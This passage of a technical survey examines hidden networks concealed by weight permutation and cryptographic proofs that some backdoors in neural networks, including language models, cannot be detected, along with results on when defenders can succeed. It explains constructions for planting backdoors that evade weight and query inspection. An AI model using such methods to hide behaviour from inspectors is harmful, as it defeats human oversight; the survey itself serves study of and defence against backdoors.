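In another respect, the problem in the theorem is easier than a real inspection, because the inspector already has labelled examples of the secret task. A real inspector doesn't know whether the sender has hidden a face recogniser, a reader of house numbers or a copy of somebody's medical records, and would have to repeat the search for each suspected task.

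### Good orderings in honest networks

The most serious gap is that EXISTS-PERM is only about whether a good ordering exists, and one can exist even if nobody planted it. For example, nobody planted one in the CIFAR-100 network that reached 90.6% on CIFAR-10 after rearrangement.

To rearrange the honest network's weights, Guo and colleagues used min-cost matching. They first trained another network on the secret task, then assigned each honest weight to a position in that network so that the total difference between the honest weights and the values they replaced was as small as possible. Within a layer, and for the usual measures of difference, this amounts to sorting both sets of weights and pairing them in order, smallest with smallest and largest with largest. If the honest layer contains 0.9, −0.4 and 0.1 and the layer to imitate is 0.12, 0.88 and −0.41, the best ordering is 0.1, 0.9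 and −0.4. In a layer with tens of thousands of weights, nearly every position gets a close match as long as the two layers have a similar spread of values.

Trained networks often do have such regular spreads. Qiu and Suda (2020), in *Train-by-Reconnect*, sorted the incoming weights of 4,096 neurons in a well-known image network and found that the sorted lists almost coincide. They saw similar patterns in most layers and in every other trained image network they examined. Neurons therefore differ mostly in the order of their weights. Qiu and Suda compared each neuron with others in the same network, so their finding only partly explains why the matching succeeds.

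The next table compares the rearranged honest networks with networks that Guo and colleagues had actually hidden. All figures are percentage accuracies on the secret task.

| Public task | Secret task | Honest network, rearranged by matching | Hidden network, opened with its key |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 90.6 | 92.84 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 91.46 | 93.09 |
| GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | 89.51 | 92.48 |
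| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.36 | 97.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 93.02 | 97.45 |
| GTSRB | SVHN | 93.45 | 96.95 |

For the CIFAR-100 carrier, the paper's text gives the hidden network's error on CIFAR-10 as 8.16%, but its table lists an accuracy of 92.84%, which implies an error of 7.16%. The table is more likely to be right, and its figure makes the gap between honest and hidden networks slightly wider.

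Guo and colleagues conclude that a tight threshold may be very difficult to choose. On these figures, a threshold of 92% for CIFAR-10 and 96% for SVHN would separate the two groups without error. But this is of little help to an inspector, because the figures in the last column come from people who had the keys, and Guo and colleagues do not report what the matching method would score on a carrier that contains a hidden network. Matching also may not be the best way to rearrange an honest network, since it copies a target without checking whether a slightly different ordering would classify more pictures correctly.

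Qiu and Suda's method does learn from the pictures. An ordinary training algorithm adjusts the weights for a while. The method then ranks the incoming weights of each neuron by value and replaces them with that neuron's original random values in the same order. After many rounds, the network contains the same numbers it started with, in different places. On handwritten digits, it misclassified about 0.24% of the test images, slightly fewer than a normally trained network. One of the networks they trained on CIFAR-10 had about 10^8,000,000 possible orderings, and the method still found good ones in an ordinary training run.

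In one trial, Qiu and Suda started with the shuffled weights of a trained digit classifier. For 25 passes through the data, accuracy rose much as it did from random weights, then stopped improving. They suspect that the earlier training had fitted the values too closely to their old places, which made the right ordering hard to rediscover. This suggests that an inspector could fairly easily find an ordering that works for a known task but fail to recover the sender's.

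*Neural Networks Trained by Weight Permutation are Universal Approximators* (2024) proves that networks with suitable random weights can approximate any continuous function of one variable through reordering alone. In its experiments, some common ways of choosing the initial weights fell short of this, so the result doesn't extend to every clean network. Still, with a loose threshold the answer to EXISTS-PERM will often be yes for a network in which nobody has hidden anything, much as clean models can have accidental triggers. An inspector with a perfect solver for EXISTS-PERM would therefore flag many clean networks along with the Trojan ones, and would have no way to tell them apart.

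### Searching keys instead of orderings

A good ordering is far better evidence when it comes from a short key. Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, study how attackers could store malicious programs in the order of a model's weights, and note that an ordering of n different items can carry log₂ n! bits of information. For a layer of 36,864 weights, this is about 506,000 bits, or 63 kilobytes. When Guo and colleagues rearranged honest weights by matching, they could put a great deal of information about CIFAR-10 into the ordering. A 128-bit key can't hold that much information, so if one turns a traffic-sign model into a good classifier of something else, somebody almost certainly trained the weights to fit the key.

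The same distinction matters when the scheme is used benignly. Guo and colleagues suggest that a company could hide a network in its own model as a watermark and prove ownership by producing the key. A rival could respond with an ordering found by matching, which would work nearly as well. The company's claim is convincing only if it can show a short key and a generator that it could not have adjusted afterwards.

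An inspector who knows the generator can search the keys instead of the orderings, and the time this takes depends on the kind of key. A random 128-bit key has 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible values, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. A password of ten lower-case letters has about 1.4 × 10^14. Each trial means rearranging the weights and classifying perhaps a few dozen pictures, since a wrong key should produce little better than guesswork. If one processor managed 100 trials per second, 10,000 processors could try all ten-letter passwords in about four and a half years. If the password were two words from a list of 10,000, there would be only 10^8 possibilities, and a single processor could try them all in under twelve days.

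To test guesses at the key, the inspector needs the details of the generator and some examples of the secret task, and may have neither. But the scheme's security clearly depends on how hard the key is to guess. The NP-completeness of EXISTS-PERM doesn't establish that security, because it holds whether the sender chooses 128 random bits or an easily guessed word.

### Later schemes, and breaking a network without finding it

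There appears to be no published detector aimed at TrojanNet itself, and no published refutation of the proof. Later work has mostly developed new ways to hide networks. *Matryoshka* (2022) and a scheme by Pan and colleagues both hide several secret models in one carrier. In the Pan scheme, all the models draw their weights from a common pool, and each secret model's key is a number, no larger than the pool's size, that sets its starting point in the pool. A pool of ten million weights therefore allows ten million keys, far fewer than the possible orderings of even one layer. The search is somewhat harder than that count suggests, because an inspector would also have to know the sizes of the pool's parts and the secret model's architecture.

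Other schemes start from the secret network and disguise it. *Steganography of Steganographic Networks* (2023) keeps the filters that matter most for the secret task and retrains the rest until the whole network performs an ordinary task. *Towards Deep Network Steganography* (2023) adds filters that interfere with the secret network's original task, and a receiver with the key can remove them. Its training procedure includes two terms solely to make the finished model statistically inconspicuous, which suggests that a secret key alone is not enough to defeat every detector.

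Few people have tried statistical tests against these schemes, so it is hard to say how well the tests work. According to *Purified and Unified Steganographic Network* (2024), almost all existing tools for finding hidden messages are built for images, video and text. The paper improvises tests for models, including one that uses the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one set of values must be shifted to match another. It also tries random keys on its own hidden networks, which hide pictures inside other pictures, and gets only very poor images. This supports the idea that a wrong key is easy to recognise, though the scheme fills in missing weights rather than permuting existing ones.

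An inspector could also try to destroy a hidden network by reordering neurons, without first establishing that it exists. *Find the Lady* (2023) explains that swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their incoming weights, leaves the network's output unchanged if the next layer's weights are swapped to match. The ResNet-50 layer with 36,864 weights has 64 output channels, which can be ordered in 64! ways, or about 10^89. TrojanNet instead moves single weights independently, which normally changes what the network computes.

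Wood and Stringer extended these harmless reorderings to move every weight of a language model, up from about 60% with an earlier method. They also exclude reorderings that leave any item in its old place. This matters in small models, where one type of hidden program survived the earlier method in the attention weights in 23% of trials because some blocks had stayed in place by chance. None of the hidden programs they tested survived the new method. In a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the most probable next token stayed the same at about 98.7% of positions, and rounding caused the remaining differences.

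The same treatment should damage a network of the TrojanNet type, because the positions listed in the key would now hold different weights. But Wood and Stringer tested hidden programs, and nobody seems to have tried the method on a hidden network. A receiver who can work out how the inspector reordered the neurons could undo the damage, and *Find the Lady* is partly about re-synchronising a permuted network. For someone who only wants to use a downloaded model safely, reordering the neurons is easy enough to do as a precaution. It does nothing against an ordinary backdoor, since the network still computes the same function and so responds to the same trigger.

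## Cryptographic proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Cryptography needs problems that are hard on average, meaning that every fast method fails on almost all randomly drawn cases, because an encryption scheme would be useless if most of its keys were easy to find. The NP-completeness proof for hidden networks does not establish this kind of hardness. Since 2022, several groups have used assumptions of average-case hardness to prove that no efficient inspector can detect certain backdoors, in some constructions even with access to all the weights. Each proof applies to a particular kind of network and compares the backdoored model with a particular kind of clean one, and its relevance to an inspector depends largely on those two choices.

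### The distinguishing game

The proofs treat detection as a game. A referee secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to produce a clean model or a backdoored one. The inspector, who knows how the attack works but not its secret key, examines the model and guesses which it is. If p is the probability of a correct guess, the inspector's advantage is |2p − 1|, which equals the gap between the true positive rate and the false positive rate. An inspector who flags 60% of backdoored models and 40% of clean ones is right 60% of the time and has an advantage of 0.2.

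A backdoor is computationally undetectable if the advantage of every polynomial-time inspector shrinks towards zero as the network grows. An inspector is polynomial-time if its running time is at most some fixed power of the network's size. Cryptographers usually also require the advantage to shrink very fast. Some of the proofs below guarantee only that it shrinks towards zero, so they don't bound the advantage for a network of a given size.

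The proofs work by reduction, like the one for EXISTS-PERM, but they start from random instances of a hard problem, which is to tell two kinds of random data apart. The reduction builds a model from the data, so that one kind yields a clean model and the other a backdoored one. Anyone who could detect the backdoor could therefore solve the hard problem.

### Backdoors that queries cannot reveal

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definitions of undetectable backdoors. They consider classifiers with two classes and backdoors with a secret key. Anyone who holds the key can change any input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm could then sell applicants a service that adjusts the last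 digits of the requested amount so that the bank always approves the loan.

The black-box theorem applies to every training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on at least this assumption. The construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and nobody without the secret key can forge one. The backdoored model checks whether part of each input is a valid signature on the rest, and changes its answer only if it is. An inspector who sends queries cannot find an input on which the model differs from the original, because that input would contain a forged signature. The backdoor therefore has no measurable effect on accuracy.

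Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that the backdoor is non-replicable, meaning that examples of triggered inputs don't help anyone create new ones. The yellow square in *BadNets* lacks this property, since anyone who sees it on one stop sign can stick a copy on another.

An inspector with access to the weights still has no efficient way to find an input that activates the backdoor, but the signature check may be visible. Goldwasser and colleagues make no attempt to hide it, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes it as easy to discover in the weights. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, applied the idea to image classifiers by running a separate signature checker beside the network. An inspector who compared the delivered architecture with the agreed one would see the extra component. A checker built from ordinary layers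 would be less conspicuous. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature schemes can be checked by a network only about four layers deep, but they do not prove that such layers would escape notice.

An inspector might instead try to disrupt the backdoor by training the model a little further. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be rewritten, with one more layer and a similar size, so that it computes the same function but ordinary gradient-based training leaves every weight unchanged. This defeats the repair, but it should also make the inspector suspicious, because a normal network's weights almost always change during training on new data.

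### Backdoors that the weights cannot reveal

The white-box theorems are harder to prove because the weights themselves must look innocent. The main one covers Random Fourier Features, a method that trains only the last layer of a network. The network computes

h(x) = sgn(Σ w_i cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)))

where ⟨g_i, x⟩ means multiplying the entries of g_i and x in pairs and adding the results, and sgn keeps only the sign of the sum. The trainer draws the lists g_i from a normal distribution and the offsets b_i at random, then leaves both alone and fits only the weights w_i to the data. An inspector therefore expects the g_i to look like random noise.

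In the backdoored version, the vectors g_i look like noise, but the product ⟨g_i, key⟩ is always close to a whole number plus one half. When the key holder adds the key to an input, the term inside each cosine shifts by about that amount. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), each feature becomes roughly its negative. For example, if three features are 0.81, −0.31 and 0.59, with weights 2, 1 and 1, the weighted sum is 1.90 and the answer is the positive class. With the key added, the features become −0.81, 0.31 and −0.59, the sum becomes −1.90, and the answer changes to the negative class.

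The difficulty of noticing this regularity comes from a problem called continuous learning with errors. The solver receives pairs (y, z), in which y is a list of normally distributed numbers. In one version of the problem z is a random fraction. In the other,

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

where s is a secret direction, γ is a scale factor, e is a small random error and "mod 1" keeps only the part after the decimal point. The task is to decide which version generated the pairs. If somebody keeps only the lists y whose z is close to one half, those lists lie in thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. Seen along the secret direction, the layers are obvious. From almost any other direction the points look like an ordinary round cloud, and in a space of several hundred dimensions an inspector has no efficient way to find the right direction.

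This assumption has much stronger support than NP-completeness would provide. Cryptographers have proved that a fast method for random cases of the problem would also quickly solve the hardest cases of certain problems on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) explains that the original proof relied on a quantum computer and that later work removed this requirement. The encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers rest on closely related lattice problems, so a detector that worked against this backdoor would threaten those standards.

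The attacker needs to tamper only with the random numbers. Even if a customer supplies the training data, specifies the algorithm and demands proof that the trainer followed it exactly, the model could still contain the backdoor unless the customer also controls or checks the source of randomness. However, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can steal the key by subtracting one from the other.

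The theorem also limits what an inspector can certify about robustness. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, whether or not anyone planted a backdoor. Suppose a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, and someone could plant an undetectable backdoor for that method. Every input to the backdoored classifier would then have an adversarial example, but no efficient test could distinguish that classifier from a robust one.

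Another theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of random weights and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In both cases, training does not change the hidden weights. Ordinary training changes every layer, so neither theorem applies to the image classifiers and language models that inspectors usually receive. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept.

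### Obfuscated networks and unreachable triggers

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to a much wider class of networks in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour and length it came from. Their method converts the network into a circuit of true-or-false operations, adds the backdoor and converts the result back into a network.

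*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives two reasons why this remains impractical. Obfuscation of this kind is believed to be possible but is still far too inefficient to use. The theorem also requires the honest networks to contain obfuscated circuits, and nobody trains networks like that. The referee in the game therefore has to tell an obfuscated clean network from an obfuscated backdoored one. A real inspector who expected an ordinary network could refuse an obfuscated one without knowing whether it was backdoored.

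Draguns and colleagues (2024) pursued a weaker goal for language models. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, they built cryptographic functions into a model's weights so that no polynomial-time inspector can find an input that activates the backdoor, even with white-box access. The inspector may still recognise that the weights contain something unusual, so the construction is not fully undetectable. It matters most for detectors that try to recover the trigger, because a wrong guess would give them no more signal than it does with the hash-based triggers described earlier.

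### A sparse direction in a trained classifier

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, tried to bring a white-box proof to image classifiers that people actually use. Their proof rests on Sparse PCA detection, the problem behind the 2022 result for ReLU networks. (PCA, principal component analysis, looks for the directions in which data vary most.) The solver receives t samples, each a list of d numbers, which all come from one of two distributions:

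N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

In the first distribution, the d numbers are independent and each has variance 1. In the second, the variance is 1 + θ along a secret direction v and 1 in every direction perpendicular to v. The vector v has length 1 and is k-sparse, meaning only k of its d entries are nonzero.

For a layer with d = 512 inputs, Choudhary and colleagues' choice of k, the square root of d rounded down, gives 22. Suppose that θ is 2, that there are 50 samples, and that the 22 non-zero entries of v are equal in size. Each of those 22 positions then has a variance of 1 + 2/22, or about 1.09. A variance estimated from 50 samples is typically off by about 0.2, so the increase is too small to pick out among 512 such estimates. An inspector who knew v could combine the 22 positions with the right signs, and 50 samples would then clearly show a variance of about 3, compared with 1 in a clean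 layer.

Without v, the inspector faces about 2 × 10^38 possible sets of 22 positions. Looking for the direction with the largest variance doesn't help either, because with so few samples in so many dimensions, pure noise has a variance of about 18 in some direction, which hides a true variance of 3.

As with orderings, the count alone does not make the problem hard, so the proof assumes that no polynomial-time method solves it when k is at most about √d and θ is small enough compared with k√(log d / t). The planted clique problem provides support for this assumption. In that problem, each pair of people in a large crowd is acquainted with probability one half, and somebody may have secretly arranged for a small group to all know one another. Nobody knows a fast way to detect such a group when it is much smaller than the square root of the crowd's size, and a fast method for Sparse PCA would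 provide one. This conjecture has less support than the lattice assumptions because it concerns random cases, and no one has tied it to the worst case. Some methods are faster than trying every set of positions, but they are still too slow for large problems.

The attack changes the final, fully connected layers of a trained classifier. It adds random noise to some of the weights and hides a sparse signal in the noise. The theorem compares the result with a reference in which the same weights received only the noise. Telling the two apart is at least as hard as Sparse PCA detection, so the advantage of every polynomial-time inspector shrinks towards zero as the layers widen.

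### How the backdoored classifiers performed

Choudhary and colleagues tested three kinds of network on three image datasets, running each combination ten times. ConvNet and ResNet-18 are convolutional networks, and ViT is a Vision Transformer, which splits an image into patches and compares them. The figures are average percentages.

| Images | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success |
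|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 |

Attack success was above 93% on CIFAR-10 but lower on most other combinations, and it varied widely between runs on the GTSRB traffic signs. The accuracy loss is given as 1.5 to 8 points in the paper's abstract but ranges from 0.2 to 9.1 in the full results.

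These losses weaken the guarantee for the two convolutional networks. Adding only the noise changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so the hidden signal caused nearly all of the loss. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the reference models scored 86.8% with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the backdoored ones 78.3% with a standard deviation of 4.3. An inspector who knew what accuracy to expect could identify most of the backdoored models by measuring their accuracy on clean images. The game permits this test because the inspector has access to the data. The theorem can still be correct, since it describes a limit as the layers widen and gives no rate, but it doesn't guarantee that backdoors in these networks are undetectable at their present size. The ViT models lost at most 1.4 points, so the same test would be much weaker against them.

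Choudhary and colleagues also ran three detectors that search for triggers: Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and FeatureRE, which searches a network's internal features. Their average advantages were 0.14, 0.21 and 0.01, with an overall mean of 0.12. The figure for Neural Cleanse overstates how well it did, because the paper counts the size of each gap but ignores its direction, and in four of the nine combinations the method flagged more clean models than backdoored ones. If the direction counts, its average is about −0.01. With only ten models of each kind per combination, a detector that flagged 30% of models at random would score about 0.16 by the paper's measure. UNICORN did better in some combinations, such as ViT on GTSRB, where it flagged five of the ten backdoored models and none of the reference models.

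The three detectors' failure is consistent with the theorem but is weak evidence for it, because none of them checks for a sparse direction in the weights. Further training on a small clean dataset cut attack success from 80.4% to 3.1% for ResNet-18 on SVHN, but left it above 99% for ConvNet and ViT on CIFAR-10.

### An inspector with the original checkpoint

Many backdoored copies would start from a public model, and an inspector may be able to download the weights that the original developer published. Comparing the two sets of weights would show which ones had changed. The theorem of Choudhary and colleagues does not rule this out, because its reference model also contains added noise. It implies only that the inspector cannot tell whether the changes are noise alone or noise that includes a backdoor. But an honest distributor rarely has a reason to add random noise to somebody else's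 model, so the inspector could reject the copy for that reason alone. The comparison is less useful if the distributor claims to have fine-tuned the model, since its weights should then differ from the original.

Choudhary and colleagues defend using a noisy model as their reference by defining a clean model through its behaviour. The noise hardly changes the classifier's answers, so a sound detector should pass the noisy model. If it cannot tell the backdoored model from the noisy one, it must either miss backdoors or raise false alarms. This argument is valid against a detector that must judge every conceivable model correctly, but in practice an inspector can accept false alarms on models that honest developers don't produce. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* similarly objects that weights with added noise no longer come from a naturally occurring distribution. An inspector without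 the original model might therefore detect the noise itself by comparing the altered weights with those that normal training produces, a possibility the proof does not rule out.

The noisy model also behaves only approximately like the original. The proof covers inputs for which the original classifier scores one class far enough above the others. Across the nine combinations, the noisy and original models gave the same prediction for between 97.17% and 99.97% of the test images.

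### Undetectable even with unlimited time

The results so far would fail against an inspector with unlimited computing time or anyone who broke the underlying assumption. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger property, statistical undetectability, which depends on the total variation distance between two distributions (half the area between their probability curves). This distance is the largest advantage any inspector can reach, however long the computation takes. If it is 0.1, the best possible inspector guesses correctly 55% of the time.

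The theorem applies to networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed table of random, normally distributed numbers and compresses n input values into a smaller number m. Training doesn't change this table.
- The remaining layers preserve distances within limits, so that close inputs to those layers give close outputs and distant ones give distant outputs.
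- The network's inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Under these constraints, the distance between the honest and backdoored networks is of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. Even an inspector who sees every weight cannot tell them apart better than this distance allows. Most current image and language models do not meet the constraints, because they train their first layer. An ordinary ReLU layer also breaks the second constraint, because it maps all negative numbers to zero.

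The key z is a list of n entries, each 1 or −1, which the first layer maps to almost exactly zero. Adding z to any input x therefore changes every entry of the input but leaves the network's output nearly unchanged. Bogdanov and colleagues call this a collision. A usual backdoor lets the key holder choose which class the network assigns, but this one only lets the key holder create distant inputs that produce nearly the same output. In the loan example, the key would not turn a refusal into an approval. It could do harm in a system that compares people or documents by causing a false match.

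Suppose the first layer compresses 10,000 values into 100. A random list of signs changes each of the 100 outputs by about 100. The best fast method known can find a list that changes them by around 10, ignoring constant factors. The planted key changes them by roughly 2 × 10^−28. If lattice problems are hard, no one without the key can efficiently find a list that changes them by nearly so little. Computers normally store weights to about seven significant digits or fewer, so in practice rounding would make the key's change far larger. Even so, in a small trial with pictures of clothing, the altered picture of an ankle boot gave an output much closer to the original's than a picture of another ankle boot did.

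Planting the key changes the weights slightly. In an honest first layer of this size, the squares of the million entries add up to 1,000,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1,414. Fixing the outputs for z near zero removes one degree of freedom from each of the 100 rows, so the average falls by about 100. An inspector can easily compute this sum, but the shift gives an advantage of only about 0.03. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that other tests cannot do much better, since their bound on the advantage, √(m/n), is 0.1 here.

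An inspector with unlimited time could try all 2^10,000 lists of signs and would certainly come across the planted key, but could not tell it from the other lists that work. An honest layer of this size has, on average, about 10^30 lists that change the outputs by no more than 2 × 10^−28, and a layer with a planted key would have a similar number. The search for a hidden network's ordering has the same problem when honest networks also have good orderings. Here, however, the theorem also limits what an inspector could learn from any other test.

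### A key that gives its holder no advantage

An undetectable backdoor adds danger only if its key lets the holder do harm that outsiders cannot. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore define a backdoor's strength by comparing the key holder with other efficient attackers. For collisions, strength is the smallest difference in outputs that an outsider can achieve, divided by the largest difference that remains when the planter uses the key. A strength above 1 means the key provides an advantage. In their construction, strength grows exponentially with n/m.

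They report, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, that the strength of the 2022 construction for Random Fourier Features is below 1. Someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as good as the planter's. The proof of undetectability is still valid, but an attacker gains nothing by planting this backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their key was more powerful than naturally occurring weaknesses because it changes an input by only about d^ε, where d is the number of input values and ε is small. For natural adversarial examples, they gave a distance of about √d. That figure comes from theorems about classifiers in general and is an upper limit on how far a typical input lies from the boundary between classes. Some networks are much easier to fool, apparently including the ones in their construction. A network of this type is therefore unsafe against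 adversarial examples whether or not it contains the backdoor, and an inspector would waste effort trying to find out whether it does.

### From theorems to working models

Collins and colleagues tested whether someone could carry out the Random Fourier Features construction without special cryptographic software. They implemented it in Python with two standard numerical libraries, then used statistical tests to compare the weights and outputs of backdoored and clean models. They found no evidence of a detectable difference. The finished model also contained no instruction that checks for the key, so an auditor who read the code would find nothing suspicious there.

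This suggests the construction is practical to build, but it is weak evidence that a particular model would resist a determined inspector. Collins and colleagues did not reproduce the reduction from lattice problems, and except where they noted otherwise, their experiments used an approximation to the distribution in the theorem. Lattice problems are hard only in high dimensions, and general statistical tests may miss a pattern that a method designed for lattices would find.

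*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* applies the Sparse PCA idea to ResNet-18 and Vision Transformers trained in the ordinary way. Choudhary and colleagues hide their signal along a random direction in the weights, whereas this method uses a direction the network has already learned. Any classifier that separates cats from dogs must represent the difference somewhere in its activations. The method strengthens that direction in the final layer, so that a suitable trigger pushes an input from one class into the other. The paper reports high attack success with almost no loss of accuracy. None of the five defences tested, which included Neural Cleanse and adding noise to the weights, removed the backdoor without making the model unusable.

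The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that no inspector can detect the backdoor in practice. It describes detection as a test between two unknown distributions of weights. The hardness of Sparse PCA does not prove this conjecture, because it assumes a random secret direction and independent random weights, and a trained network has neither. The direction may also be easier to guess than a random one. An inspector with sample images could estimate the direction between every pair of classes, which for ten classes means only 45 pairs, and check whether the final layer responds unusually strongly along any of them. This check would miss the backdoor if clean networks respond just as strongly, as the paper predicts. The inspector would then need a collection of clean models to learn what a normal response looks like, but the paper considers only inspectors who have none.

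## Proofs about when a defender can succeed

The undetectability proofs assume that the defender must judge a whole model without a suspicious input to start from, and that the attacker can set the weights or the random numbers used to produce them. Under different assumptions, a defender is sometimes guaranteed to succeed. Each theorem below depends on what the attacker may choose and what the defender receives, and some restriction of this kind is unavoidable.

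### Detection without assumptions about the attacker

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) examines how well a detector can perform when it must work against every possible poisoning attack. In the paper's game, a coin toss decides whether the N training examples stay clean or an attacker replaces a share γ of them. An ordinary training algorithm then produces a model from the examples. The detector receives the model and some extra clean examples, and guesses whether the training data was poisoned.

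To prove a limit, Pichler and colleagues give the detector more help than an inspector would have: the training data, then the exact distribution of clean examples, and finally the distribution of poisoned ones as well. Extra information cannot make the best detector worse, so any limit on a well-informed detector also applies to an inspector who has only the model. Even with all this help, the probability of a wrong guess is at least

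½ − (γN / 2) × TV(P₀, P_b)

where P₀ and P_b are the distributions of clean and poisoned examples and TV is the total variation distance between them. If the attacker replaces about 100 examples and the distance is 0.001, the detector is wrong at least 45% of the time. A conspicuous trigger such as the yellow square gives a distance close to 1, and the formula then sets no useful limit.

The main theorem concerns a detector that knows the clean distribution but not the attack. Suppose clean images are spread evenly over all possible images, while poisoned images are spread evenly over some unknown 1% of them. The distance between the two distributions is 0.99, yet the detector can notice the difference only if images start to repeat. There are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, so repeats almost never occur. According to the theorem, a detector that must handle every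 attack at this distance needs at least about 10^3,698 training examples to reduce its error to 25%. If there were infinitely many possible images, no such detector would do better than guessing.

This is a worst case, and real photographs are not spread evenly. The definition also counts any change to the training data as a backdoor, even one that does not affect the model's behaviour. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors work in particular settings, and conclude that those detectors must rely on an assumption about the attacker, stated or not. Neural Cleanse, for example, assumes that the trigger is a small patch.

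### Catching a trigger as it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, restrict the attacker and give the defender an input to judge. Their game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class of functions with yes-or-no answers.
2. Chance draws an input x* from that distribution to serve as the trigger.
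3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must decide which.

The defender sees the whole function and can draw more ordinary inputs, but the attacker knows the defender's method. The random draw in step 2 makes defence possible. For example, if the functions allowed are those that answer yes to exactly one input, an attacker who knew x* from the start could choose an f that answers yes only to x* and an f* that answers yes only to some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that answers yes to one input, together with a different input, and could only guess whether the function had a backdoor.

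How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class is, as measured by its VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, rules that approve every loan below some limit have a VC dimension of 1. A suitable limit can approve or refuse any single loan, but no limit approves a loan of $9,000 and refuses one of $5,000. Rules with both a lower and an upper limit have a VC dimension of 2. They can produce all four patterns for two different amounts, but with three amounts they cannot approve the smallest and largest while refusing the middle one.

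For a class of VC dimension d, the best defender with unlimited computing time wins with probability

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ(dε) means dε multiplied by some constant factor. The proof shows that a defender can always win with probability at least 1 − 15dε. If d is 10 and the backdoor changes one input in 10,000, that is 98.5%. If d is a million and ε is the same, the attacker can reduce every defender to guessing. The VC dimension of neural networks grows with the number of weights, so for a large network the guarantee covers only backdoors that change a minute share of inputs. Rare triggers are hard to find by testing, but in this game they are easier to catch.

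The defender wins by training a replacement for the suspect function. In the example with d = 10, the defender draws 2,000 ordinary inputs, labels them with the suspect function and uses them to predict the answer for the suspicious input. The chance that the sample contains an input changed by the backdoor is at most 20%, so the prediction usually reflects the original function. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if most of the predictions contradict the suspect function's answer.

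The learning method in this proof takes exponential time, but for some classes a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in the class from random examples, to any desired accuracy and with high probability. The defender can use that algorithm instead, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable when ε is small enough. The reverse is not true, because Christiano and colleagues construct a class that is easy to defend but infeasible to learn, though it consists of artificial random functions.

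For general programs, efficient defence is impossible if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to assign each input a bit that looks random. A punctured version of the key works on every input except x* and reveals nothing about the correct bit there. The backdoored program contains the punctured key and the wrong bit for x*, and obfuscation hides this special case. A defender who has the program and x* cannot efficiently tell whether the program's output on x* is correct. A defender with unlimited time would almost certainly succeed, because the backdoor changes the output on only one of 2^n inputs.

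Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions and gives its answer at the end of a branch, called a leaf. If inputs are evenly distributed, one in 1,024 reaches a given leaf ten questions deep. Suppose the trees have at most 100 leaves and the backdoor changes fewer than one input in a million. The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that follows the same two paths as the trigger x*, so those paths must contain at least 20 questions between them. In the original tree, a random input reaches a leaf ten or more questions deep at most 10% of the time, so the trigger's path in the backdoored tree is usually at least 11 questions long. A defender who rejects every input that reaches a leaf ten or more questions deep therefore wins at least 90% of the time, and needs to run the tree only once.

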